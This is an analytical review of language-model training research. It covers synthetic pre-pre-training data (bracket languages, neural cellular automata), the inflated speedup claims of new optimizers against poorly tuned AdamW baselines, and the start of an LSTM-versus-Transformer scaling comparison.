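*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared several artificial languages as a first phase of training. The best was k-Shuffle Dyck, which has k types of bracket. Every opening bracket needs a later closing bracket of its own type, but pairs of different types may cross, as in "([)]". A 160-million-parameter model did best with 500 steps of this language before 10,000 steps of web text, and much longer bracket training made the final loss worse. Training first on random strings also made it worse, so the extra steps alone do not explain the gain.

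Their measure, the token-efficiency gain, charges the synthetic tokens to the method:

gain = 1 − (synthetic tokens + text tokens) / (baseline's text tokens)

In their worked example, 500 synthetic steps and 6,000 text steps match 10,000 text steps, a gain of 35%. The speedup ratio is 1/(1 − gain), here 1.54×. In their largest test, a one-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens instead of 1.63 billion, a gain of 33% or a ratio of 1.48×. Each synthetic token replaced about 17 tokens of text. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which searches for programs that generate such data, cites a later result by Jiang and colleagues in which models needed only 55% to 86% of the original data, or ratios of 1.82× to 1.16×.

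The 1.48× speedup comes from a single run with 1.6 tokens per parameter, whereas a compute-optimal run has about 20. If the saving were fixed at 0.53 billion tokens, the speedup in a run of 20 billion tokens would be 1.03×.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested how reliable such gains are in short runs. They used six European languages, three model sizes, two tokenizers, four bracket languages and three random seeds, with 655 million tokens of text per run. Their algorithm finds the first checkpoint after which the pre-pre-trained model's loss stays at or below the baseline's final loss, so a single lucky checkpoint doesn't count. It then adds the synthetic tokens to the model's token count and computes the gain as above. If the pre-pre-trained model never reaches the target, the algorithm swaps the two models and makes the result negative. As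 printed, it still adds the synthetic tokens after the swap, although the baseline never trained on them, so the reported negative gains are too small in magnitude.

Even so, some results are as low as −33%. For the smallest models, 20 of the 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket type gained with all three seeds, 6 lost with all three, and 22 gave mixed or negligible results. English did best, with a consistent gain in 7 of 8 combinations. The tokenizer made a large difference. The generator writes each bracket as a number, and the tokenizer with the poorer results splits numbers into digits, so a single bracket can take several tokens.

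Riazhskykh and colleagues think more training is unlikely to change which model performs best, because the loss curves were stable over the last 3,000 steps. This is weak evidence because they used a cosine schedule, and any loss curve flattens as the learning rate approaches its minimum.

### Cellular automata as training data

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used longer runs and a different source of data. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together at each step, each based on the cells around it. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network determines how the cells update.

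The grid has 12 by 12 cells with ten states each, and opposite edges connect. For every training sequence, the program generates a network with random weights and a random starting grid. The network computes each cell's next state from the 3-by-3 block around it, with a tiny amount of randomness. The program keeps only sequences that the compression tool gzip cannot shrink to half their size, which removes those whose grids freeze or repeat. Each 2-by-2 block of cells becomes one token from a vocabulary of 10,000. A grid takes 36 tokens plus start and end markers, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about 53 successive grids. Because every sequence has its own rule, a model can predict the next grid well only by inferring the rule from the grids before it.

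Lee and colleagues trained models with between 400 million and 3 billion parameters on 164 million of these tokens. They then kept all the weights except the input embeddings and the output layer, which depend on the vocabulary, and trained on text. They compared the result with four baselines. One started on the text directly, with random weights. The other three had a first phase of the same length on brackets, on general web text (C4) or on educational web text (FineWeb-Edu). The speedup formula is

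S = (P_b + T_b) / (P_m + T_m)

where P is the number of tokens in the first phase and T the number of text tokens needed to reach the baseline's final loss. For the baseline with random weights, P_b is zero. Charging the synthetic tokens to the method is correct, but it makes almost no difference here, because 0.16 billion tokens are a tiny part of runs of up to 98 billion.

For a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, another collection of web pages, a first phase of automata data lowered the final perplexity from 14.66 to 13.82 (5.7%). Brackets lowered it to 14.36, and ordinary text gave no gain (14.69 and 14.66). The results with automata varied by about 0.01 across four seeds. Mathematical text and program code showed gains of 4% to 5%.

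The two runs on FineWeb-Edu are the most useful for judging how the speedup changes. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, had 4% lower perplexity and a ratio of 1.3×. With 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens, perplexity was 6% lower and the ratio was 1.6×. During the 3B run, the ratio grew while the reduction in perplexity held steady.

### What the growing ratio shows

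Lee and colleagues conclude that the benefit is not a temporary effect of initialization. The table compares three possible forms of the speedup, all of which give 1.6× at 98 billion tokens. It uses the constants given earlier for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which were fitted to other data, so only the pattern is meaningful, not the exact values.

| Shape | Ratio at 49B | Ratio at 98B | Perplexity gain after 49B | Perplexity gain after 98B |
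|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed saving of 37B tokens | 4.0× | 1.6× | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Constant multiplier | 1.6× | 1.6× | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Constant loss gap | 1.5× | 1.6× | 4.7% | 4.7% |

A pure fixed saving would have made the ratio fall steeply, so the growing ratio rules it out over the range of this run. The steady perplexity gain adds no further evidence, because a constant percentage gain in perplexity is a constant gap in loss, which by itself implies a growing ratio.

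The same arithmetic explains much of the rise in speedup from 1.3× for the smaller model to 1.6× for the larger one. On this curve, a 4% improvement in perplexity corresponds to a speedup of 1.35× at 32 billion tokens and 1.49× at 98 billion, so the speedup would have risen even if both models' perplexity had improved by the same percentage.

The points within the 3B run all lie on one cosine schedule, so only the last gives the ratio for a finished run. Sharing a schedule probably did not cause the growth, because it tends to push the ratio towards 1 late in the run.

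The two FineWeb-Edu runs differ in batch size and learning rate as well as in model size and length. The 3B run used batches eight times as large and a fifth of the learning rate. It made about 23,000 updates, compared with 61,000 for the smaller model. The starting weights may matter for longer in the 3B run because its updates were fewer and smaller.

### A better start for the baseline

"An effect of initialization" can mean that the benefit fades as training continues, but the growing ratio is evidence against that. It can also mean that the synthetic phase corrects a poor choice of random starting weights, which a better choice would have avoided without extra training. The benefit could then last for the whole run without being evidence of the value of synthetic data.

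Lee and colleagues checked this second possibility with a 400-million-parameter model. Its perplexity was 17.83 when training started from random weights and 16.32 when it trained first on automata data. Two other ways of setting the starting weights failed to replace this synthetic phase. Random weights matching the automata-trained model's simple statistics gave 17.77, and a formula that imitates the attention patterns of trained models gave 17.81.

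*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 400-million-parameter experiment on 9 billion tokens of text and measured a 5.4% perplexity gain from training on automata data first. In that setup, the token embeddings start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, while all other weights start with 0.02. Using 0.02 for the embeddings as well improved the baseline's perplexity by 9.0%, and models with and without the synthetic phase then finished with about the same perplexity. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a 9.0% gain at 9 billion tokens corresponds to a speedup of about 1.6×.

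They did not search again for the best amount of synthetic data under the new initialization, so this experiment alone does not show that automata are useless. Their other tests strengthen the case. With a 336-million-parameter model, they tuned the initialization separately for each method and added the synthetic phase on top of a fixed amount of text. Brackets and automata both helped when the model had 50 or 100 million tokens of text. At 1 billion tokens, the gain disappeared under the best initialization, which scales each weight matrix according to its dimensions, but persisted under the others. Pre-pre-training thus looked like a fixed saving when the baseline was well initialized, and like a lasting gain only when it was not.

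Stern and colleagues also tested whether it helps to spend part of a fixed compute budget on synthetic data. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens did no better, in loss or in benchmark scores, when 0.5 billion of them were synthetic. When only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them gave a lower loss than any of the synthetic data did. Power laws fitted to each method's results had no better constant than the baseline's and no significantly better exponent. The fits cover only three compute budgets within a factor of nine, which is too narrow a range to rule out a small difference in exponent.

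The comparison with ordinary text as a first phase has a weakness too. Lee and colleagues found that 164 million automata tokens beat even 1.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with a speedup of 1.4×. In their setup, as in Hu and colleagues', the text phase had its own learning-rate schedule and the optimizer restarted afterwards. Stern and colleagues found that this restart raises the final loss when both phases use text. Part of automata's apparent advantage over text may therefore come from the restart.

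It is less clear what the model retains from the synthetic phase. Hu and colleagues identified which attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that look up earlier tokens, mattered most for brackets. After training on text, those heads still mattered more than randomly chosen ones. Stern and colleagues found that a model starts to lose its ability to predict the synthetic data as soon as it switches to text. Mixing the same data into every batch prevented this forgetting but did not significantly improve the loss on text. The findings are compatible, since a model may keep its mechanism for looking up earlier tokens while forgetting the rules of brackets.

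This evidence removes the main reason for treating the 1.6× figure as a property of synthetic data. It doesn't directly refute the result, because Stern and colleagues tested no model above 1 billion parameters. Repeating the 3B comparison with a tuned initialization would settle the question.

### Larger models and longer runs

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text. The first phase was usually 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, of k-Shuffle Dyck, and the main measure was the average score on ten benchmarks. With 21 billion tokens of text, 9 of 12 combinations of model size and text collection gained at least 0.6 points. A first phase of ordinary text changed the score little. On Marin, a mixture of mostly web text, the 3B model gained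 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds. These gains were much more stable than those in the small runs of Riazhskykh and colleagues. On OLMo3, a mixture with more scientific text, the 3B model did not gain and the 1B model lost half a point. Neither the share of mathematics nor the share of web text explains the difference between the two mixtures.

The longest runs on Marin gave these average scores for the 3B model:

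| Text tokens | Baseline | With bracket phase |
|---|---|---|
| 21B | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| 42B | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| 63B | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| 84B | 62.0 | 63.3 |
| 100B | 64.7 | 65.9 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues report a saving of at least 21 billion tokens. The model with the bracket phase scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the baseline was still at 62.0 after 84 billion. With the bracket tokens included, the saving is at least 20 billion tokens and the ratio is at least 1.31×.

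The ratio is smaller at the end of the run. The baseline finished at 64.7, and the other model had reached only 63.3 after 84 billion tokens of text, so it needed more than 85 billion tokens in total to match. That puts the ratio below 1.18×. But this compares a finished baseline with an unfinished model, so the lower ratio does not mean that the benefit faded. The learning rate fell only in the last 10% of the run, and the baseline gained 2.7 points in its last 16 billion tokens, compared with 1.2 in the 21 billion before. The 1.31× figure compares two unfinished models at the same constant learning rate. Five checkpoints and no finished shorter runs are not enough to distinguish a fixed saving from a constant multiplier.

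The score gap itself did not shrink, staying between 1.1 and 1.6 points throughout. At 7 billion parameters it was smaller, between 0.3 and 1.0 points, and was largest at the last checkpoint, after 75.5 billion tokens. By then the 7B model had trained on only about 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 for the 3B model. These results are good evidence that a benefit can persist in larger models and longer runs. But as Stern and colleagues point out, this study also used one initialization throughout, so the baseline may again have had room to improve.

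### Why benchmark scores and losses can disagree

Yamaguchi and colleagues do not claim an improvement in validation loss. The loss they report is from a memory test, averaged over a whole passage that contains the same list of nouns twice. On Marin, the 3B model with the bracket phase had a lower loss on this test at all five checkpoints. On C4, the difference changed sign: −0.039, +0.014, −0.033, −0.021 and +0.008. The benchmark average on C4 was still higher at every checkpoint, by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

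Such disagreement is possible because validation loss averages over every token, and nearby words are enough to predict many of them. If a model gets better at retrieving something from far back in the text, only some of its predictions improve, and the average may hardly move. But a benchmark can consist entirely of such cases. LAMBADA, for example, scores only the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only from the whole passage. On Marin at 3B parameters and 21 billion tokens, the bracket phase raised the LAMBADA score by 3.1 points but lowered the score on the reading test RACE by 0.6.

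The results for different synthetic tasks fit this explanation. Across the four text collections, training first on bracket matching raised the 3B model's average by 1.3 points, and training first on automaton prediction raised it by 1.2. Both tasks require finding a particular earlier position. Training first on removing duplicates from a list, which requires only a record of what has already appeared, lowered the average by 7.2 points.

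A lower loss may also fail to raise benchmark scores. A model gets a multiple-choice question right only when it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one, so better predictions elsewhere do not raise its score. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, training first on automata data lowered perplexity on mathematical text by 5%, but the share of school mathematics problems that the fine-tuned model solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a programming test, Lee and colleagues found no significant gain over the baseline that started from random weights.

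Benchmark differences of a point or two can also come from something other than the synthetic data. Stern and colleagues saw an average benchmark score rise from 0.088 to 0.108 with one kind of synthetic data at their smallest compute budget, although the loss on text did not improve. A first phase of ordinary web text raised the score almost as much, to 0.106.

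## Comparing optimizers: why claims of twofold speedups shrank

The gain from synthetic data disappeared once Stern and colleagues gave the baseline better starting weights. The speedups claimed for new optimizers shrank in a similar way, on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues list ten papers that compare a new optimizer with AdamW. The claimed speedup is 2× in eight of them, 3× in one and 1.4× in another. Yet companies still trained nearly all large models with AdamW in 2025, when most should have switched if those speedups held in large runs. The notable exception was Kimi K2, which used a variant of the optimizer Muon.

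### What the optimizers do

After each batch, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The optimizer turns the gradient into a step. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and updates the parameter w by

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes step sizes similar across parameters, but smaller where the gradient is noisy. The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter towards zero with strength λ.

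Sophia divides the averaged gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature instead of √v and caps the result. Muon works on a layer's whole weight matrix, rescaling the independent directions of the averaged gradient matrix to about the same strength. It approximates this operation with five rounds of matrix multiplication. When Muon is used, AdamW still updates the embeddings and the output layer. SOAP rotates the gradient into coordinates computed from its recent history, then takes an Adam step in those coordinates. Muon and SOAP are called "matrix-based" optimizers, while AdamW and Sophia treat each parameter separately.

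### Tuning in three stages

Wen and colleagues compared ten alternatives with AdamW, using models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one, two, four and eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, which is the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues found to be about compute-optimal. Every comparison used the final loss of a completed run.

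Most of the work went into tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, weight decay, warmup length and batch size. In the first stage, the researchers varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for every optimizer in six settings: three model sizes at the smallest budget, and the smallest model at the three larger budgets.

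The best values of only some hyperparameters changed with model size or data. For AdamW these were the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size, and for Muon only the learning rate. The second stage retuned these in six more settings. The third stage fitted a formula to predict each best value from model size and data. These formulas were used to choose hyperparameters for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, where a full search would have taken too much compute.

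To turn losses into speedups, they fitted a power law with a floor to AdamW's final losses as a function of the number of tokens, separately for each model size. They then used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's loss. Dividing that number by the tokens the other optimizer used gives a token-equivalent speedup.

No optimizer achieved a speedup above about 1.4×. Matrix-based optimizers gave roughly 1.3× for models up to 520 million parameters, and the others stayed below 1.2×. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best ratios were about 1.1×. The original SOAP paper, which had tuned its AdamW baseline separately, claimed 1.4×, closer to these results than any other paper's claim.

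### How a weak baseline inflates the ratio

Many optimizer papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues show that for a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe speeds up AdamW by as much as 2×. An optimizer no better than tuned AdamW would therefore look twice as fast when compared with untuned AdamW, and a true speedup of 1.3× would look like 2.6×.

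Sophia's inventors did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which makes the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. With shuffled data, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models under 500 million parameters.

A badly tuned baseline can also produce a false trend. The tuning runs for the 130-million-parameter model include one with no weight decay but otherwise the same settings as the tuned AdamW. In the table, this run is the baseline and the tuned AdamW is the "new method". The threshold is the baseline's final loss. The number of tokens that tuned AdamW needs to reach this threshold comes from a power law with a floor, fitted to the tuned losses.

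| Data budget | Loss without weight decay | Loss of tuned AdamW | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× Chinchilla | 3.545 | 3.529 | 1.08× |
| 2× | 3.436 | 3.409 | 1.20× |
| 4× | 3.359 | 3.322 | 1.38× |
| 8× | 3.310 | 3.262 | 1.76× |

Both columns of losses come from AdamW, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the new method has a better exponent or a lower floor. The apparent advantage arises because weight decay matters more in longer runs. Everett and Qiu found that its best strength grows roughly with the square root of the training length, so a baseline tuned on short runs and then extended falls further behind the longer it trains. Halving AdamW's learning rate is a milder mistake, which adds a false speedup of about 1.1× at both the smallest and the largest budget.

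A fair comparison requires tuning each optimizer's hyperparameters separately. The best weight decay is about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for the matrix-based optimizer Kron and 0.6 for Lion, which steps by the sign of the averaged gradient. A shared value of 0.1 would handicap Kron and Lion. The new optimizer needs as much tuning as the baseline. In a 520-million-parameter run at the largest budget, doubling SOAP's learning rate removed its lead over MARS, a variant of AdamW designed to reduce noise in the gradient.

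### Constant ratio or constant number of tokens saved

The final losses of the 520-million-parameter models are enough for a rough test of how Muon's speedup changes with the length of training. Counting 20 tokens for each parameter outside the embeddings, the smallest budget is 10.7 billion tokens. AdamW's four losses fit the curve

L = 2.791 + 0.319·(D / 10.7 billion)^(-0.464)

to within 0.001. After 10.7 billion tokens, Muon's loss is 3.073. AdamW's reducible loss at that threshold is 0.282, so it needs (0.319/0.282)^(1/0.464), or about 1.3, times as many tokens. The same calculation for all four budgets gives:

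| Muon's tokens | AdamW's loss | Muon's loss | Tokens AdamW needs for Muon's loss | Ratio | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7B | 3.110 | 3.073 | 14.0B | 1.31× | 3.3B |
| 21.5B | 3.023 | 3.002 | 26.2B | 1.22× | 4.7B |
| 42.9B | 2.958 | 2.945 | 51.7B | 1.20× | 8.7B |
| 85.9B | 2.913 | 2.900 | 108.9B | 1.27× | 23.0B |

Muon clearly gives more than a fixed saving over this range. The number of tokens saved grows sevenfold while the ratio stays between 1.20× and 1.31×. If the saving had stayed at 3.3 billion tokens, the last ratio would have been 1.04×. A line through the first and last points on the plot of T_m against T_b has a slope of 0.79 and an intercept of −0.4 billion tokens, which is close to a constant multiplier of 1.26× with no fixed saving.

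The small changes in the ratio probably mean little, because an error of 0.003 in the loss would change the first ratio by about 2% and the last by about 6%. SOAP's ratios at the same four budgets are 1.25×, 1.20×, 1.02× and 1.29×. The third is almost certainly low because of tuning or random variation, since SOAP's final loss in that run was only 0.001 below AdamW's. A paper that tested SOAP only at this budget would have reported no speedup.

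Wen and colleagues conclude from their results that the speedup of matrix-based optimizers rises with the data budget. At 130 million parameters, the same calculation gives a rise from 1.24× to 1.38× for SOAP, which fits that conclusion, but Muon starts at 1.41× and ends at 1.38×. At 16 times the Chinchilla budget, SOAP finished ahead of Muon with both 130 and 300 million parameters, so the better optimizer depends on how long the run is.

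### Does the speedup shrink in larger models?

The fall to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters is the most discouraging result because it suggests that the speedup could disappear in the models companies actually train. But the evidence for this fall is weaker than the evidence that the 2× claims were inflated.

At this size and the largest budget, a speedup of 1.1× corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.005, so small tuning errors can noticeably change the measured speedup. The hyperparameters came from the fitted formula instead of a search. Wen and colleagues checked the formula against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters and found it accurate to within 0.003 in loss, but only for AdamW at the smallest budget. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, some of the decline in its speedup is due to tuning error.

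By contrast, an earlier study by Qiu and colleagues (2025), which Everett and Qiu summarize, found that Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer kept a speedup of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the researchers scaled the learning rate and weight decay appropriately with model size. A follow-up by Wen and colleagues in 2026 found a speedup of about 1.1× for standard Muon at every budget from one to eight times Chinchilla. The speedup for a variant called Muon Hyperball rose from about 1.2× to 1.3× over the same range. So the small ratio may come from how people configure Muon in larger models and not from matrix-based optimizers in general.

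Wen and colleagues also fitted a formula for loss, based on model size and data, to 16 runs. It predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW with 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla budget, with losses of 2.573 and 2.571 using the printed constants. This difference is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.005 and 0.003). The formula also gives Muon a higher loss floor than AdamW (1.81 against 1.73), but it was fitted to models no larger than 1.2 billion parameters. The prediction is therefore very weak evidence about large models.

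Even the 1.1× speedup had no visible effect on benchmark scores. After training on 193 billion tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter models averaged 67.15 on ten tests with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon. NAdamW, which differs from AdamW only in how it averages recent gradients, also reached a speedup of about 1.1× when measured by loss.

### Why benchmarks disagree about the winner

In the same month as Wen and colleagues, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, an independent comparison based on about 2,900 training runs. They also found that many methods beat AdamW, but the best methods were different. For models with 720 million parameters and batches of a million tokens, the best were MARS and AdEMAMix, which extends AdamW with a second, much slower average of past gradients. Muon was not among the leaders.

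Batch size explains part of the disagreement. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and AdEMAMix and MARS reduce that noise by averaging over many steps in different ways. The most thoroughly tuned runs in this benchmark used models with 124 million parameters and batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, because smaller ones would have left their 128 processors partly idle. Larger batches leave less noise to remove, so extra averaging helps less. Batch size strongly affected how MARS ranked, since it did poorly with the smallest batches and came second to AdEMAMix with batches of 262,000 tokens.

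The tuning also differed. Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimizer on runs near the Chinchilla length and kept those settings for longer runs. At 124 million parameters, SOAP and a version of Muon with weight decay on all parameters clearly outperformed AdamW after 1 billion tokens of small-batch training, but the gap narrowed as the runs got longer. This looks like a fixed saving, but the settings may also have no longer suited the longer runs. When the researchers retuned at 16.8 billion tokens with the larger batches, SOAP and this version of Muon moved closer to AdEMAMix. By then, AdamW also did better with a β₂ of 0.999 than with the usual 0.95, where a higher β₂ means that past squared gradients affect updates for longer.

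For their larger models, Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, some of them carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues searched more widely for models with 520 million parameters and found that the best learning rates were mostly 0.004 to 0.008.

The later paper *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (Li, Fan and Li, 2026) ran Muon under both protocols. With the Semenov recipe, AdamW and Muon reached almost the same final loss, at 3.0450 and 3.0424 with 210 million parameters, and 2.8001 and 2.7999 with 720 million. The 210-million-parameter models used about four times the Chinchilla budget. At that budget, Wen and colleagues' 300-million-parameter models show a loss difference of 0.015 between the two optimizers. A reported speedup of Muon over AdamW is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size, the learning rates and the amount of tuning.

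*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) claims the largest published speedup for Muon, about 2×. Wen and colleagues point out that it tested only the Chinchilla budget and used the same values of common hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, for both optimizers, which can leave AdamW poorly tuned. They also criticize it for comparing unfinished runs, because early loss curves tend to exaggerate the gaps between optimizers. At the Chinchilla budget, they measured a speedup of 1.3× to 1.4× for Muon on models of up to 520 million parameters.

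### Early leads that do not last

Loss curves can cross even when both runs use the same optimizer. Some settings make the loss fall quickly at first and then level off, and Wen and colleagues produced this effect by changing only the weight decay. The setting that ends up worse can have a speedup well above 1 at a threshold in the first half of the run. Its ratio is below 1 at a threshold reached after the curves cross, and it has no ratio at the better setting's final loss because it never reaches that loss.

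Such a crossing is worse than a fixed saving, which never makes a method slower than the baseline. The two cases can look the same early in training, and distinguishing them requires finished runs of the intended length.

### Ratios that need more baseline than anyone trained

In the last row of the 520-million-parameter table, the 108.9 billion tokens that AdamW would need to match Muon's final loss of 2.900 are an extrapolation, because AdamW's longest run was 85.9 billion tokens and ended at a loss of 2.913. Many optimizer comparisons share this weakness, which arises whenever both optimizers train for the same maximum length and the new one wins.

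The choice of extrapolation has a modest effect on Muon's speedup. Extending a straight line through AdamW's last two points, on a logarithmic token axis, gives 1.22× instead of the fitted curve's 1.27×. Using the baseline's final loss as the threshold avoids extrapolation. Muon passed AdamW's final loss of 2.913 between 42.9 and 85.9 billion tokens, and interpolating between Muon's measured losses gives a ratio of 1.22× to 1.24×.

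The choice matters more for claims that a speedup grows. Everett and Qiu trained models far beyond the Chinchilla budget, up to 256 times that budget for a 51-million-parameter model, or about 260 billion tokens. Muon's token multiplier over AdamW stayed roughly constant, extending the 520-million-parameter results above to much longer runs. SOAP's multiplier was also roughly constant, perhaps with a further gain at the end. ADANA, an Adam-like optimizer whose memory of past gradients lengthens during training, started well behind Muon but overtook it in the longest runs, and its multiplier over AdamW kept rising.

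A rising multiplier could again come from a baseline whose settings weren't retuned for longer runs. Everett and Qiu tested for this by choosing the best learning rate and the best memory for AdamW's squared gradients separately at every training length, and ADANA's advantage over AdamW still grew. The best memory rose from about 20 steps at the Chinchilla budget to 1,280 steps at 128 times that budget. The best learning-rate schedule also changed with length, from linear decay at the Chinchilla budget to cosine decay at 8 and 32 times that budget.

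This makes ADANA the best candidate so far for an optimizer whose speedup changes with scale. But the largest multipliers are at losses lower than any AdamW reached, so their size depends on the formula fitted to AdamW. The long runs also used tiny models. The largest model in the study, with 253 million parameters, stopped at eight times the Chinchilla budget, which gave ADANA's advantage less time to grow.

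### Five thresholds in one run

Most papers report one ratio per run, usually at the baseline's final loss. Li, Fan and Li report five. Their two optimizers, Muon-NSR and Muon-VS, change Muon by shrinking the parts of the gradient that have been noisy in recent steps. The baseline is Muon itself, not AdamW, and the thresholds are Muon's losses after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its run. For Muon-NSR the step ratios at two model sizes were:

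| Share of Muon's run | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210M parameters: Muon's loss | 3.359 | 3.270 | 3.185 | 3.092 | 3.042 |
| 210M parameters: ratio | 1.14× | 1.10× | 1.04× | 1.03× | 1.09× |
| 1.2B parameters: Muon's loss | 3.017 | 2.867 | 2.790 | 2.754 | 2.746 |
| 1.2B parameters: ratio | 1.08× | 1.08× | 1.09× | 1.14× | 1.30× |

The smaller model's ratio falls almost to 1 and then recovers, and most of the larger model's rise comes in the last fifth of the run. A reader who saw only the first and last columns would mistake these patterns for a slowly fading speedup in the smaller model and a growing one in the larger.

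The learning-rate schedule probably causes much of this, since a shared schedule pushes the ratio towards 1 where both loss curves are steep. The smaller model's loss falls fastest, in relative terms, between 60% and 80% of the run, where the ratio is lowest. On the larger model, Muon's loss fell by only 0.008 in the last fifth of the run, and Muon-NSR finished 0.011 below it, so Muon-NSR passed Muon's final loss with more than a fifth of its steps left. In all five of the paper's Llama settings, the ratio rises between the 80% and 100% thresholds.

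A small improvement therefore looks like a large speedup when the loss curve is flat near the end of a run. The curve that Wen and colleagues fitted to finished Muon runs would convert a loss gap of 0.011, at this model size and budget, into a speedup of about 1.14×, not 1.30×. This conversion is rough because the two studies used different training data and tokenizers. But the paper's headline speedup of 1.33×, for Muon-VS, comes from the same run and threshold, so it probably overstates what a separately planned, shorter run would save.

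The paper also repeated some runs with the same settings and the same nominal random seed. Most final losses changed by about 0.001 or less. But at 720 million parameters, Muon-NSR's loss rose from 2.7916 to 2.7945, which removes about a third of its 0.0083 advantage over Muon.

### Fewer steps, but slower ones

The extra computation in each step matters most when the speedup is small. With 300 million parameters, Muon-VS reached Muon's final loss with a speedup of 1.28× in steps and 1.24× in time. At an early threshold, the speedup was only 1.09× in steps and 1.05× in time, so the same overhead removed almost half of the gain.

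In *CAST*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured a small gain of this kind in a much larger model. CAST is a gradient clipping method. It shrinks unusually large gradients before AdamW uses them, by an amount that depends on each weight matrix's recent history. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 19 billion parameters for 5,000 steps, or 84 billion tokens, and compared CAST with nine other ways of processing gradients. AdaGC had the lowest training loss of the nine. CAST reached AdaGC's final loss at step 4,639, in 7.2% fewer steps, a ratio of 1.08×.

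A CAST step took 44.41 seconds on average, compared with 43.58 seconds for a simpler method called ClipByValue. Multiplying steps by seconds gives 206,000 seconds for CAST and 217,900 for 5,000 steps of ClipByValue, a saving of 5.5%, or a ratio of 1.06×. This comparison uses AdaGC's loss target but ClipByValue's step time, so the time saved relative to AdaGC is more than 5.5% only if AdaGC's steps take longer than ClipByValue's.

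*CAST* compares one run of each method, with the learning rate held constant after warmup. The runs are therefore unfinished, and learning-rate decay could still change the gap between the methods or their ranking.

Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that good implementations of Muon and SOAP can keep the extra computation per step below 10%. A full 10% overhead would reduce a 1.3× speedup in tokens to about 1.18× in time, and would cancel the 1.1× speedup they measured at 1.2 billion parameters. NAdamW reached about the same 1.1× without Muon's matrix multiplications, so this smallest change to AdamW may have saved the most time at that size.

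## From the LSTM to the Transformer: a speedup that grows with compute

Most of the optimizers above gave a speedup of less than 1.5× over AdamW, and for most of them the ratio changed little as runs got longer. A new architecture can have a much larger effect. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, which it partly overwrites at each step. A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens in its context available and uses attention to look up the relevant ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at many sizes and found that the Transformer's speedup over the LSTM rises steadily with compute.

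### The scaling experiments

Gundlach and colleagues compared three families of models. Their "Modern Transformer" uses components that are standard today. The "Retro Transformer" replaces four of them with versions close to the 2017 design: an older activation function, normalization after each block instead of before it, an older encoding of word positions, and a different learning-rate schedule. The LSTM has one layer and follows a recipe Melis and colleagues published in 2017, so it represents good practice from just before the Transformer.

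The models are small, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The researchers trained them on web text from C4, cut into sequences of 128 tokens, with 40 training tokens per parameter. To choose learning rates, they tried eight values at each of 11 model widths, separately for each family, in short runs with 5% of the compute-optimal amount of data. They then fitted a power law to predict the best learning rate for any size. They also removed dropout from the old LSTM recipe. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it memorizing a small dataset, but it hurts performance when the model never sees the same text twice. Without it, the loss of a test LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9.

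For each family, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached at each amount of compute, starting at 10^16 FLOPs. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(-0.067) for the LSTM

L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(-0.093) for the Modern Transformer

The Retro Transformer has a constant of 74.9 and an exponent of 0.089, close to those of the modern version. The constant is the reducible loss the formula would give at one FLOP, where no model exists, so the Transformer's larger constant does not mean that it starts out worse in practice.

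### From two loss curves to a CEG function

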